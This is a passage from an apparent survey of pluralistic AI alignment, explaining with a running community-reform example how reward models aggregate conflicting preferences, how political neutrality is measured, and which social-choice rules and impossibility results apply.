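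Even when a model adopts a group's view as instructed, it may misrepresent that group. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, told four models to answer survey questions as people with particular characteristics, and compared the results with real surveys from the United States and 63 countries. The models exaggerated how far identity predicts opinion. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. On the international questions, all four models were also 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at predicting individuals' answers than simple statistical baselines that used the same demographic information.

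A change in the answer is thus no proof that steering worked. Wu and Bodhwani propose a direct check:

Δ = distance(unsteered answers, group's real answers) − distance(steered answers, group's real answers)

Steering helps only if Δ is above zero. Suppose 70% of the stability group opposes a higher membership fee. The chatbot opposes it in 40% of its answers without steering, and in 100% when told to speak for the group. Both figures are 30 percentage points from the group's actual 70%, so Δ is zero even though steering changed the answers.

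Common tests of steerability would miss this error. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes two of them. Value Kaleidoscope pairs 31,000 moral scenarios, such as stealing food to feed orphans, with 218,000 perspectives. OpinionQA uses 1,498 survey questions and 91,000 pairings of a question with a demographic group. When the request names a group, a model succeeds by giving the majority's answer, so the chatbot that always opposed the fee would pass even though 30% of the group disagrees.

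### Stating a view as often as people hold it

Under a strict form of distributional pluralism, the chatbot would tell three in every hundred members that the community should abolish its rules. Each would hear a fringe view as a plain recommendation, with no sign that it is rare. The chatbot would present false or harmful opinions in the same way. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the answers to reasonable ones, which again raises the question of who decides what is reasonable. They see distributional pluralism as mainly useful for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey before paying for a real one. A member who wants advice has little reason to want a randomly drawn opinion.

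The chatbot could instead report the shares: 55 members favour R and 45 favour S. Current models are also better at this than at imitating individual respondents. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave models 59 economic questions from a 2019 US survey. In one test, a model answered many times as a survey participant, and the researchers counted its answers. In the other, it stated the percentages directly. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the survey's.

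| Model | Error when answering as participants | Error when stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, before post-training | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, after post-training | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, made Olmo better at estimating public opinion but much worse at reproducing it, because the trained model kept giving similar answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) likewise finds that the percentages a model states are closer to human opinion than the answers it gives. Claude Opus 4.6 still misplaced about 14% of the answers, and the questions covered only economic opinion in one country. Older models did worse on *SimBench* (2025), a broader test built from 20 datasets, in which guessing equal shares scores 0 and perfectly matching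 the human answers scores 100. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below 0.

### Whose judgments define success

We can't say that a model covers the reasonable views, or matches the real shares, without specifying which population it represents. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup within it. Suppose the community lies in a country where only 10% of people would support R. A distributional model of the country would recommend R one time in ten, and an Overton model might leave it out as a fringe view, but a model of the community would treat R as the majority position. The choice of population therefore partly determines what the community's members hear.

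A model can also match the whole population closely while making large errors about the groups within it. If it mistook the 55 supporters of R for supporters of S, and the 45 supporters of S for supporters of R, it would predict 45% support for R instead of 55%. The total would be off by only ten points, even though the model was wrong about every member. If the two groups were the same size, the total would be exactly right.

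Smaller subgroups reveal such errors, but estimates for them are less reliable because each contains fewer people. Results also depend on how people are grouped. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, grouped people by the values that their past judgments suggested, and these clusters predicted their judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups did. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a cluster that predicts well need not be a group that its members would recognize. People grouped by an algorithm may not know that the group exists, so they may be unable to object, as members of a trade union or a congregation can, when a model misstates their views.

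Among the studies that met their criteria, Wu and Bodhwani found none that tested Overton pluralism's coverage separately for countries or subgroups. Researchers therefore know little about which views one group finds reasonable but another does not.

### Offering several answers at once

If a chatbot can give more than one answer, it can satisfy more people without knowing who is asking. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, work out how many more. In their model, a chatbot offers k answers, a rival offers one, and a randomly chosen user picks a favourite. They prove that a suitably trained chatbot can win at least

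k / (k + 1)

of the time against any rival, whatever the users' preferences. That is 50% with one answer, 67% with two and 90% with nine. No method can guarantee more for every population.

The proof treats the problem as a game in which k + 1 players each submit one answer, and the player whose answer the user likes best wins. If all of them use the same strategy, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1). Cai and Zheng show that some shared strategy is an equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by switching to another. A rival who takes one player's place therefore wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and one of the other k answers wins the rest of the time. The guarantee cannot be higher because tastes may be so scattered that each of the k + 1 answers is equally likely to be the user's favourite.

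The community of 100 is an easier case than the theorem allows for, because a chatbot can give everyone their favourite by offering two answers, R and S. But common training methods may not produce both. When most people prefer one response, these methods tend to make the model give it almost every time, so a second answer would almost always be R again and the 45 would still prefer S. Cai and Zheng prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons with any rival, has this weakness. Nash learning is the best possible method for a single answer, but in some populations extra answers add almost nothing to its guarantee.

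The theorem depends only on which answers users like, not on whether those answers are true. A user who gets her favourite answer may also never read the other side's. Under Overton pluralism, the system tries to show her both.

### Neutrality as equal approval

Many people want a chatbot to be politically neutral, which is a different aim from showing every view. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) rejects defining a neutral chatbot as one that never changes anyone's mind, because a model trained to have no effect on opinions would hide good arguments, or even lie, to keep people from changing their minds.

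Stray proposes maximum equal approval instead. On a controversial question, the chatbot should give the answer that the same percentage of people on every side would approve of, with that percentage as high as possible. Approving of an answer means saying that it fairly includes one's perspective, so people can approve of an answer and still disagree with parts of it. The percentages come from a survey. The table applies the idea to three possible answers about the reform, using invented figures.

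| Answer | Change group approving | Stability group approving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stresses the harm done by the present rules | 55 of 55 (100%) | 27 of 45 (60%) | 82 |
| B: gives both cases equal space | 44 of 55 (80%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 80 |
| C: like B, with a fuller account of the change group's complaints | 55 of 55 (100%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 91 |

If only A and B were available, counting approvals would choose A, because the change group is larger. Maximum equal approval would choose B, even if the change group had 90 members, so it protects the group of 45 as much as the group of 55.

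The definition is ambiguous about answer C. C satisfies everyone B does and 11 more people, but its approval percentages are unequal, so a strict reading rules it out. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which would allow C. That reading seems better, since requiring equal percentages here would lower one side's approval without raising the other's.

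The method has other weaknesses. Somebody must decide what the sides are, and the three members who want to abolish the rules may not count as one. A side could also refuse to approve any answer that states an inconvenient fact. Stray offers the rule as a democratic default when nobody knows of a better one, and does not claim it always gives the ideal answer.

### How companies and governments define neutrality

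AI companies have mostly measured neutrality with automated tests instead of surveys. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) measures five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions, and reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones.

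Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses pairs of requests that set the same task from opposite sides. For the reform, one request might be for an essay in favour of R and the other for an essay in favour of S. A model then grades whether the two essays show equal quality and effort. Across 1,350 pairs, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 94% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97% and GPT-5 in 89%. This is close to a test of steerable pluralism, but it also requires that both sides get equally good help. It is less informative about what a chatbot volunteers when nobody names a side. In both companies' tests an AI model did the grading, so a bias shared by the grader and the tested model could go unnoticed.

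In a 2025 study by Sean Westwood and colleagues, Americans compared models' answers to political questions and judged which way they leaned. Poole-Dayan and colleagues matched these ratings with their own results for seven models on 15 questions. Raters saw all seven as leaning towards the Democrats, and the models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think.

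An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. A developer that favoured reform could not make its chatbot recommend R by default, but the chatbot could argue for R if a user asked. The order does not apply to the chatbots the public uses. Its examples of ideological dogma, such as diversity, equity and inclusion, come from one side of American politics. Stray's survey could show whether people on both sides regard the resulting answers as fair.

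### From answers to binding decisions

A chatbot's answer can include R, G and S because the reader makes the choice. An AI system that acts for the community must implement one of them, and none of the three kinds of pluralism determines which. Describing all the reasonable options does not settle the choice. Steering does not settle it either, because one member can instruct the system to adopt R and another to keep S, and someone must then decide whose instruction to follow.

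Distributional pluralism does yield a decision, but a poor one. If the system adopted R with 55% probability and S with 45%, the change group could expect 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 and the stability group 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. Both would do better under G, which gives them 6 and 5. The lottery never selects G because it depends only on each person's first choice.

Wu and Bodhwani likewise distinguish describing people's opinions from choosing what to do about them. A system may describe both groups fairly and still need a separate rule for choosing between them. Equal approval does not remove that need. Even if 80 per cent of each group accept the chatbot's summary of the dispute, their approval does not show which rules they would accept.

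Systems that act also make many smaller choices on the way to a result. Ratto and colleagues point out that they use tools, divide up tasks and work through many steps. A system that manages the reform might draft the new rules, choose the date of the vote and decide whom to remind about it. Each step could favor one group even if everything the system says is balanced. Ratto and colleagues therefore propose recording whose perspectives the system used and how it settled conflicts between them, and setting in advance the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to people.

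## Learning the preferences of opposed groups

The running example specifies how much each group values full reform (R), gradual reform (G) and the present rules (S). A real system isn't given this information and usually learns from people's comparisons of outputs. If developers pool the comparisons from both groups, the system learns a single ranking for the whole community. Learning what each group wants generally requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

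### Pooled comparisons as a vote

Standard reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If people share one ranking and make only occasional mistakes, scores fitted to their comparisons recover that ranking. No single set of scores can describe everyone when people's rankings differ.

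Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any output, the fitted scores rank outputs by their Borda scores. An output's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The measure is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule based on it in the 18th century.

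The proof starts from the best possible fit, where a small change to any one output's reward would make the predictions worse. At that point, each output's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate, which is its Borda score. All outputs are compared with the same set of alternatives, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. An output with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

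Mathematicians knew versions of this result long before language models. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to RLHF. They call anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to pay for college. The reward model cannot tell the two groups apart because it never receives the users' incomes.

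In the community of 100, suppose every member compares every pair of options. An option earns a point each time a member prefers it.

| Option | Points against R | Points against G | Points against S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| G | 45 | – | 55 | 100 |
| S | 45 | 45 | – | 90 |

The fitted rewards are about 0.13 for R, 0 for G and −0.13 for S. These differences are small, but training can magnify them. Under the drift penalty described earlier, the ideal trained model multiplies each option's original probability by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model starts out equally likely to choose each option, a β of 1 gives probabilities of 38% for R, 33% for G and 29% for S. With a β of 0.1, R gets 75% and S only 5%. With a β of 0.02, the model chooses R about 99.9% of the time, so the 45 members of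 the stability group almost always get their worst option.

G loses under Borda here, although Halpern and colleagues note that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable outputs over polarising ones. Every member ranks G second, so it earns 100 points whatever the sizes of the two groups, and the larger group's favourite always earns more. The comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted by least squares to people's numerical ratings would learn the average rating instead. That average is 5.55 for G, 5.5 for R and 4.5 for S, so G would narrowly come first.

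People who know how the system counts can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If 11 members of the stability group claimed to prefer G to S, G would rise to 111 points and beat R. The stability group would then get an option it values at 5 instead of one it values at 0. The change group could respond by claiming to prefer S to G, and the comparisons would become less and less informative about what anyone wants.

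### When the vote follows a different rule

Developers often change the rule without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace the individual answers to each comparison with the majority's answer before fitting the reward model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win. R wins two contests, G one and S none, so the order stays the same. But the training data now record every 55–45 split as unanimous, so they no longer show that the stability group exists.

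An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, conclude that choosing a loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, amounts to choosing a voting rule. They describe research on designing loss functions to imitate particular rules, so that developers can choose one deliberately.

Real reward models also depart from the theorem because they calculate all scores from shared parameters, so they cannot score each output independently. Sharing parameters lets them score outputs nobody has compared, but Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that it can also make the fitted model reverse a unanimous preference between two outputs. This happens when other comparisons have more influence on the shared parameters. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

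### Near-copies can change the winner

Suppose someone offers two versions of the gradual reform, G1 and G2. They differ only in that G2's text is a little clumsier, so all 100 members slightly prefer G1. The totals become:

| Option | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| R | 110 | 165 |
| G, or its better version G1 | 100 | 200 |
| G2 | – | 100 |
| S | 90 | 135 |

G1 now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about reform. It gains 100 points from being preferred to its near-copy, and the comparison counts this slight preference the same as a strong one.

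The same trick works for the present rules. If the list instead contains S1 and a clumsier S2, S1 beats R by 190 points to 165. So whoever draws up the list can make any of the three options win without misreporting any preferences. If the list contained two identical versions of G and members split evenly between them, R would stay ahead with 165 points to 150 for each version.

Election officials can remove duplicate candidates from a ballot, but language model developers often have a model generate the candidates. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a model tends to produce many paraphrases of a few answers. The number of paraphrases of each answer depends on how the developers sampled and filtered the text. If a model writes eight proposals for gradual reform and one for keeping the rules, people's comparisons among the eight can raise the ranking of the best one, even though those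 comparisons don't show whether people prefer reform to keeping the rules.

Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which treats outputs as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. Each output is weighted by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other output, so G1 and G2 would split the weight that G had alone. Adding near-copies then has little effect on the learned rewards, provided people's preferences change smoothly with the text.

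The example doesn't meet that condition, because G1 and G2 are almost identical but all 100 members choose G1. If G1 and G2 each get half of G's weight, R and S keep their old rewards but G1 still wins. The remedy would work better if people chose almost at random between nearly identical texts. Someone also has to decide which texts count as similar. Software that compares wording may rate G and R as similar, although they differ in the one respect the community cares about, which is whether its members can reverse the change.

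Replacing individual answers with the majority's would rank R first again, because a majority prefers it to each of G1, G2 and S. This keeps near-copies from changing the result here, but only by discarding all information about the size of the minority.

### What happened when developers kept the disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues used feedback from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to test how much such choices matter. They presented the study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, at AAAI-26, a 2026 AI conference. Each participant rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety filters. People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time.

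Conservatives rated the responses about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained separate models on equal amounts of liberal and conservative feedback, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit people's preferences without building a separate reward model. Across seven base models, training on liberal feedback gave emotional awareness scores 4.9 percentage points higher than training on conservative feedback. The two kinds of model did not differ significantly in toxicity.

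The method of handling disagreement made a larger difference. The table shows how much training on toxicity ratings changed the models' toxicity scores. Lower scores are better.

| What the researchers did when raters disagreed | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Used the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | −0.146 |
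| Kept only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. Having more training data could explain part of this, but averaging did almost as well even though, like majority voting, it leaves only one rating per response. The poor result for unanimous cases is less surprising, since raters agreed on few responses. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for two-point ratings. In a separate test on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while another training method, group relative policy optimisation, reduced it by only 0.020.

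These figures show that removing disagreement from the data can weaken training even when everyone wants the same result, such as less toxic text. They do not prove that technical choices matter more than whose feedback developers use, because the political comparison found a difference in emotional awareness, while the tests of disagreement and rating scales measured toxicity. GPT-4o-mini also scored all the trained models by one standard. Ali and colleagues found that its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but liberals and conservatives did not judge whether the models represented them.

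People also disagreed about toxicity within each political group. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, liberals' ratings scored 0.39 and conservatives' 0.33. A model trained on "conservative feedback" therefore still combines the views of people who disagree, much as a model of the stability group combines the views of those who fear bad results and those who object to the procedure.

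### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Suppose each member compares only R with S, and 55% choose R. The community could be the divided one from the running example, or it could be 100 nearly indifferent people who would each choose R 55% of the time. The data would be the same, although choosing R would deeply disappoint 45 people in the first community and hardly anyone in the second. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that one comparison per person cannot distinguish such cases, even in simple models of how people choose.

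Asking the same person a second question helps. Suppose each member also compares G with S. The table shows the answers the system would receive if the indifferent members chose G over S 55% of the time as well, and answered the two questions independently.

| One member's two answers | Two opposed groups | Nearly indifferent members |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers R to S and G to S | 55% | 30% |
| Prefers S in one answer only | 0% | 50% |
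| Prefers S in both answers | 45% | 20% |

The totals for each question are still 55–45 in both communities, but the pairs of answers differ completely. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify every type of preference in a population and how common it is. A developer who deletes the participants' identifiers can no longer tell which answers came from the same person. Replacing names with random codes would preserve that link, although a long record of someone's moral choices could still reveal their identity.

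### Methods that keep preferences apart

Researchers have developed several alternatives to the single pooled reward. Some need only ordinary anonymous comparisons, while others need several answers from each person.

#### A distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of possible scores and a probability for each. An output that everyone finds acceptable would have scores close together, while R's might spread widely because some people value it highly and others not at all. Explained variance estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between outputs rather than from hidden context.

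They tested the method on data in which some raters judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. It detected answers on which the two standards conflicted, without information about which standard each rater had used. A system can then be cautious about such answers. Giving more weight to an answer's low scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

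The method works with anonymous comparisons, so developers can apply it to existing datasets. It does not identify who holds which view. Wide ranges for R and S would not show that the people who like R are the ones who dislike S, because the method learns a separate range for each output. A wide range also does not always mean that people disagree about values. Raters may have been tired or understood the instructions differently. Because anonymous comparisons can fit both a divided and an indifferent population, the learned ranges depend partly on the method's assumptions.

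#### Several reward models

Another approach learns one reward model for each group without knowing in advance who belongs to which. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a mixture of such models and then tries to avoid favouring the majority. A common way to fit a mixture is expectation-maximisation. It first estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group, given the current reward models. It then refits each group's model, giving more weight to the answers of people who probably belong to that group, and repeats both steps.

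Suppose the first guess for group 1 predicts that its members prefer R to S, and G to S, 60% of the time, while the guess for group 2 predicts 40% for both. A member who gives both of these answers belongs to group 1 with probability

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69%

if the two groups started out equally likely. Her answers then pull group 1's reward model further towards reform, which makes the next estimate more certain. After enough rounds, the two models describe the change group and the stability group.

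This requires several comparisons from each person, and the developers must decide how many groups to look for. If they allow only two groups, the three members who want to abolish the rules end up in one of them. The procedure can also settle on a poor division if its initial guesses are bad.

Even if the mixture divided the groups perfectly, their scores would not be comparable. In the Bradley–Terry formula, adding 100 to all of a group's scores changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. The gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose, which is only an indirect sign of how much they care. The mixture can therefore learn that one group ranks R first and the other ranks S first, but not whether a score of 10 means the same in both groups.

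#### People as points in a space

Many people fall between two camps, but a mixture has to treat each of them as an uncertain member of one camp or the other. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the ideal-point model, an older idea from psychology. It represents options as points in a space and gives each person an ideal point, so that a person prefers whichever option is closer to that point. In the simplest case, the options lie on a line with S at 0, G at 5 and R at 10. A firm supporter of reform has an ideal point of 10. Someone with an ideal point of 4 prefers G, then S, then R.

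PAL learns both the space and a small number of prototypes, which are typical ideal points. It treats each person's ideal point as a blend of these:

ideal point = w₁ × prototype 1 + w₂ × prototype 2 + …

The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. With prototypes at 0 and 10, the person at 4 has weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The method needs several comparisons from each person in the training data, but a new user needs to answer only a few questions, because the space and the prototypes are already fixed and the system only has to find that user's weights.

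Blends always lie between the prototypes, so PAL can misrepresent people with more unusual views. If someone's ideal point is at 15, the system can place them no closer than 10. A single line also cannot represent a member who likes both R and S but despises half-measures such as G, though a space with more dimensions could.

The available data is another limit. Chen and colleagues found that common preference datasets contain little disagreement because their creators told raters to follow rigid criteria. If raters are told to prefer the more cautious answer, their comparisons show how well they applied that instruction, and no later analysis can recover what they would have preferred without it. To test PAL on people who differed more, the researchers built a partly artificial dataset of personas.

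#### Shared ingredients

*LoRe* (2025) applies a similar idea to rewards instead of ideal points. It learns a small set of basic reward functions that all users share, then describes each user by a combination of them. For disputes about rules, one basic function might reward better results and another slower change. Two opponents of R could then have different combinations, one weighted mainly toward results and the other toward pace.

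*LoRe* reports better predictions than earlier methods for both training users and new ones, and it needs few comparisons from each new user. But those comparisons only determine how much of each existing ingredient the user gets. If the original users never showed that they cared about who makes a decision, the method has no ingredient for that concern. A new user who would accept any result of a fair vote might then look undecided, or might seem to care about pace.

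#### Strength of preference

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model how strongly people prefer one output to another. Their method extends DPO with a strength s that varies across comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = average over s of 1 / (1 + e^(−s × difference in score))

People nearly always choose the higher-scoring output when s is large, and choose almost at random when it is small. Training uses ordinary comparisons, with no information about who made them, to learn how s varies.

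On PRISM, a dataset of judgments by more than 1,500 people chosen to capture differences in values, MixDPO raised one small model's win rate from 51% to 62%. The win rate is the share of answers that an AI judge preferred to those of the same model before preference training. The learned strengths varied less on a more uniform dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. On that dataset, the version that did best on PRISM had a lower win rate than ordinary DPO (58% versus 69%), but another version did slightly better than DPO.

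MixDPO cannot represent the central conflict of the running example. Because s is always positive, everyone in the model leans towards the higher-scoring output, some strongly and others weakly. The community's 55–45 split would be treated as a weak preference for R that everyone shares. Imai and colleagues, who acknowledge this limit, model how strongly people respond to a common idea of quality, not disagreements about what quality is.

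None of these methods produces a decision. An and Du point out that separating the groups does not by itself solve the problems of combining their preferences. A developer who trains an accurate reward model for each of two groups and then adds the scores has chosen an aggregation rule, as has a developer who pools the groups' comparisons.

### Who gets asked

A reward fitted to pooled data gives every comparison equal weight, so people who answer more questions have more influence on it. If each member of the stability group answers twice as many questions as each member of the change group, the data contain 90 choices of S over R for every 55 choices of R over S, and S gets the higher reward. Imai and colleagues trained a model with DPO and found that it tended to fit the preferences of education groups with few comparisons less well than it fit preferences overall.

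Developers can save money by asking fewer people and having an AI system predict everyone else's answers from descriptions of them. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. If the system mistook six reform supporters for defenders of the present rules, S would have 102 points, G 100 and R 98, and the community's result would change.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to spend a limited number of questions in this situation. Their method estimates the value of asking person i a question as approximately

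expected error removed × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1)

Here Uᵢ measures how accurately the data already represent that person, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is a constant. The weight wᵢ lets developers give priority to a chosen group. A lower ρ gives more priority to people whom the data represent poorly. With the values the researchers used, ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, removing the same amount of error counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with a Uᵢ of 0.7 as for someone with a Uᵢ of 0.9.

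The researchers measured the gap in average accuracy between models trained only on predicted answers and models trained only on true ones. Using their method to choose which 20% of the true answers to ask for closed 75% to 86% of that gap. Asking where the prediction was least certain, with the same priorities, closed 40% to 49%.

Giving one group priority made the data less accurate for others. In one test, the researchers doubled the weight of a group containing 10% of the people, without giving extra priority to people the data represented poorly. More than a third of the questions then went to the favoured group. The data on that group became 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate, but average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-represented people both fell. In a separate check on two of the datasets, however, four sets of priorities changed each measure of the trained models' accuracy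 by at most 0.13 percentage points. So asking a group more questions can make the data on its preferences more accurate without making the trained model much more accurate for that group.

The main tests in these experiments used synthetic personas, and others used stored survey answers, which the researchers revealed as the method required them. None of the experiments put the questions to real people, who can decline to answer or change their minds. Some people may also give a misleading answer if they know how the system will use it.

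### When people change their answers

All these methods treat a person's answers as evidence of a fairly stable preference. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested this assumption with decisions about who should receive a kidney transplant. Participants chose between two imaginary patients described by eight features, such as their number of dependent children and years on the waiting list. Each session contained 60 choices. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order each time. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

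On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated scenario between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were least consistent when the choice involved many trade-offs. In simple models fitted separately to each session's answers, each person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Systems predicted the choices of the least stable participants less accurately. Models trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these participants than for the most stable ones.

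Changes of this size would make the division between two opposed groups less clear, but it would still be visible. If every member gave the opposite of their true answer 10% of the time, support for R over S would appear as 54% instead of 55%. In the two-question test, 18% of members would give mixed answers instead of none, still far below the 50% expected in an indifferent community. But a system that asked each person only one or two questions could easily mistake a firm supporter of S who gave an uncharacteristic answer for a moderate.

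Unequal consistency causes a bigger problem. Suppose the change group always answers the same way, while each member of the stability group chooses R over S one time in five. The comparisons would then show 64% support for R. Separate reward models would also give the stability group smaller gaps between its scores, as if its members cared less, when they might only find the question harder. Keswani and colleagues found that people who took more factors into account changed their answers more often, so a method that treats consistency as strength of preference could give too little weight to people who see merit on both sides.

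It is also unclear which changes a system should ignore. Some participants relied increasingly on the single feature they considered most important. They may have been taking a shortcut because they were tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow the second kind of change but not the first, and that the two can't be distinguished from records of choices. Collecting more comparisons would show the pattern in greater detail but not its cause.

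A system would have to ask people for their reasons. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes that a language model help each person think through their values in conversation, then turn the result into a reward function for that person. This could reveal why a member of the stability group objects to R. The method takes people longer than a click, and the model's questions could influence the preferences they are meant to clarify.

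## Choosing one action when groups want opposite things

Even if the system has learned exactly how much each member of the community values full reform (R), gradual reform (G) and the present rules (S), it still has to choose one option for all 100 people. Reasonable aggregation rules give different answers.

### What each rule would choose

Majority rule compares the options in pairs. R beats both G and S by 55 votes to 45, however strongly the minority objects. The utilitarian rule picks the option with the highest total score. Maximin picks the option with the highest score for its worst-off person. The Nash product multiplies together each member's gain over the disagreement point, which is zero in this table.

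| Rule | R | G | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | R |
| Sum of scores | 550 | 555 | 450 | G |
| Sum, with the change group's scores 10% higher | 605 | 588 | 450 | R |
| Score of the worst-off member (maximin) | 0 | 5 | 0 | G |
| Nash product, one member from each group | 0 | 30 | 0 | G |

Multiplying all 100 scores (the Nash product) would give the same choice, because R and S each give somebody a zero, which makes the product zero. The Nash product also favours equal results when nobody gets zero. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but the first answer has the higher product, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

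Maximin and the Nash product can protect a minority more than many people would accept. If 99 members wanted R and one member gave it a 0, both rules would choose G, even though R would have 990 total points to G's 599. The Nash product's choice also depends on the disagreement point. If that point is the default S instead of zero, the rule keeps S.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a ranking for the whole group while meeting these conditions:

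- The rule accepts every possible combination of rankings and always returns a complete and consistent one. If it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking puts A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on what they think of C.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group's ranking follows whatever the others want.

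Arrow proved that no rule meets all of them when there are three or more options. Majority rule fails only on consistency, and it is consistent in the running example, where it ranks R above G and G above S. The options lie on a line from most change to least, and each member likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Majorities are always consistent when preferences have this shape.

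Arrow's theorem therefore does not rule out a sensible choice for this community. It rules out a rule that a developer could install in advance and rely on whatever people turned out to want. Suppose the members divided differently:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | R | G | S |
| 35 | G | S | R |
| 25 | S | R | G |

The 25 want to keep the rules but prefer a clean break to years of gradual change. R now beats G by 65 to 35, G beats S by 75 to 25, and S beats R by 60 to 40. Whatever the system chooses, a majority prefers something else. If it holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the third option, the order decides the result. Starting with R against G leads to S, starting with G against S leads to R, and starting with S against R leads to G.

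Borda's rule always produces a consistent ranking, but it breaks the third condition. This is why adding a near-copy of one option could change the winner when the system learned from pooled comparisons.

Arrow's conditions use only rankings, and Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using scores instead does not solve the problem unless one person's scores can be compared with another's. The Nash product does not require this comparison, but it measures every score from the disagreement point, so its ranking of any two options also depends on that third outcome.

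### Harsanyi's theorem and the choice of weights

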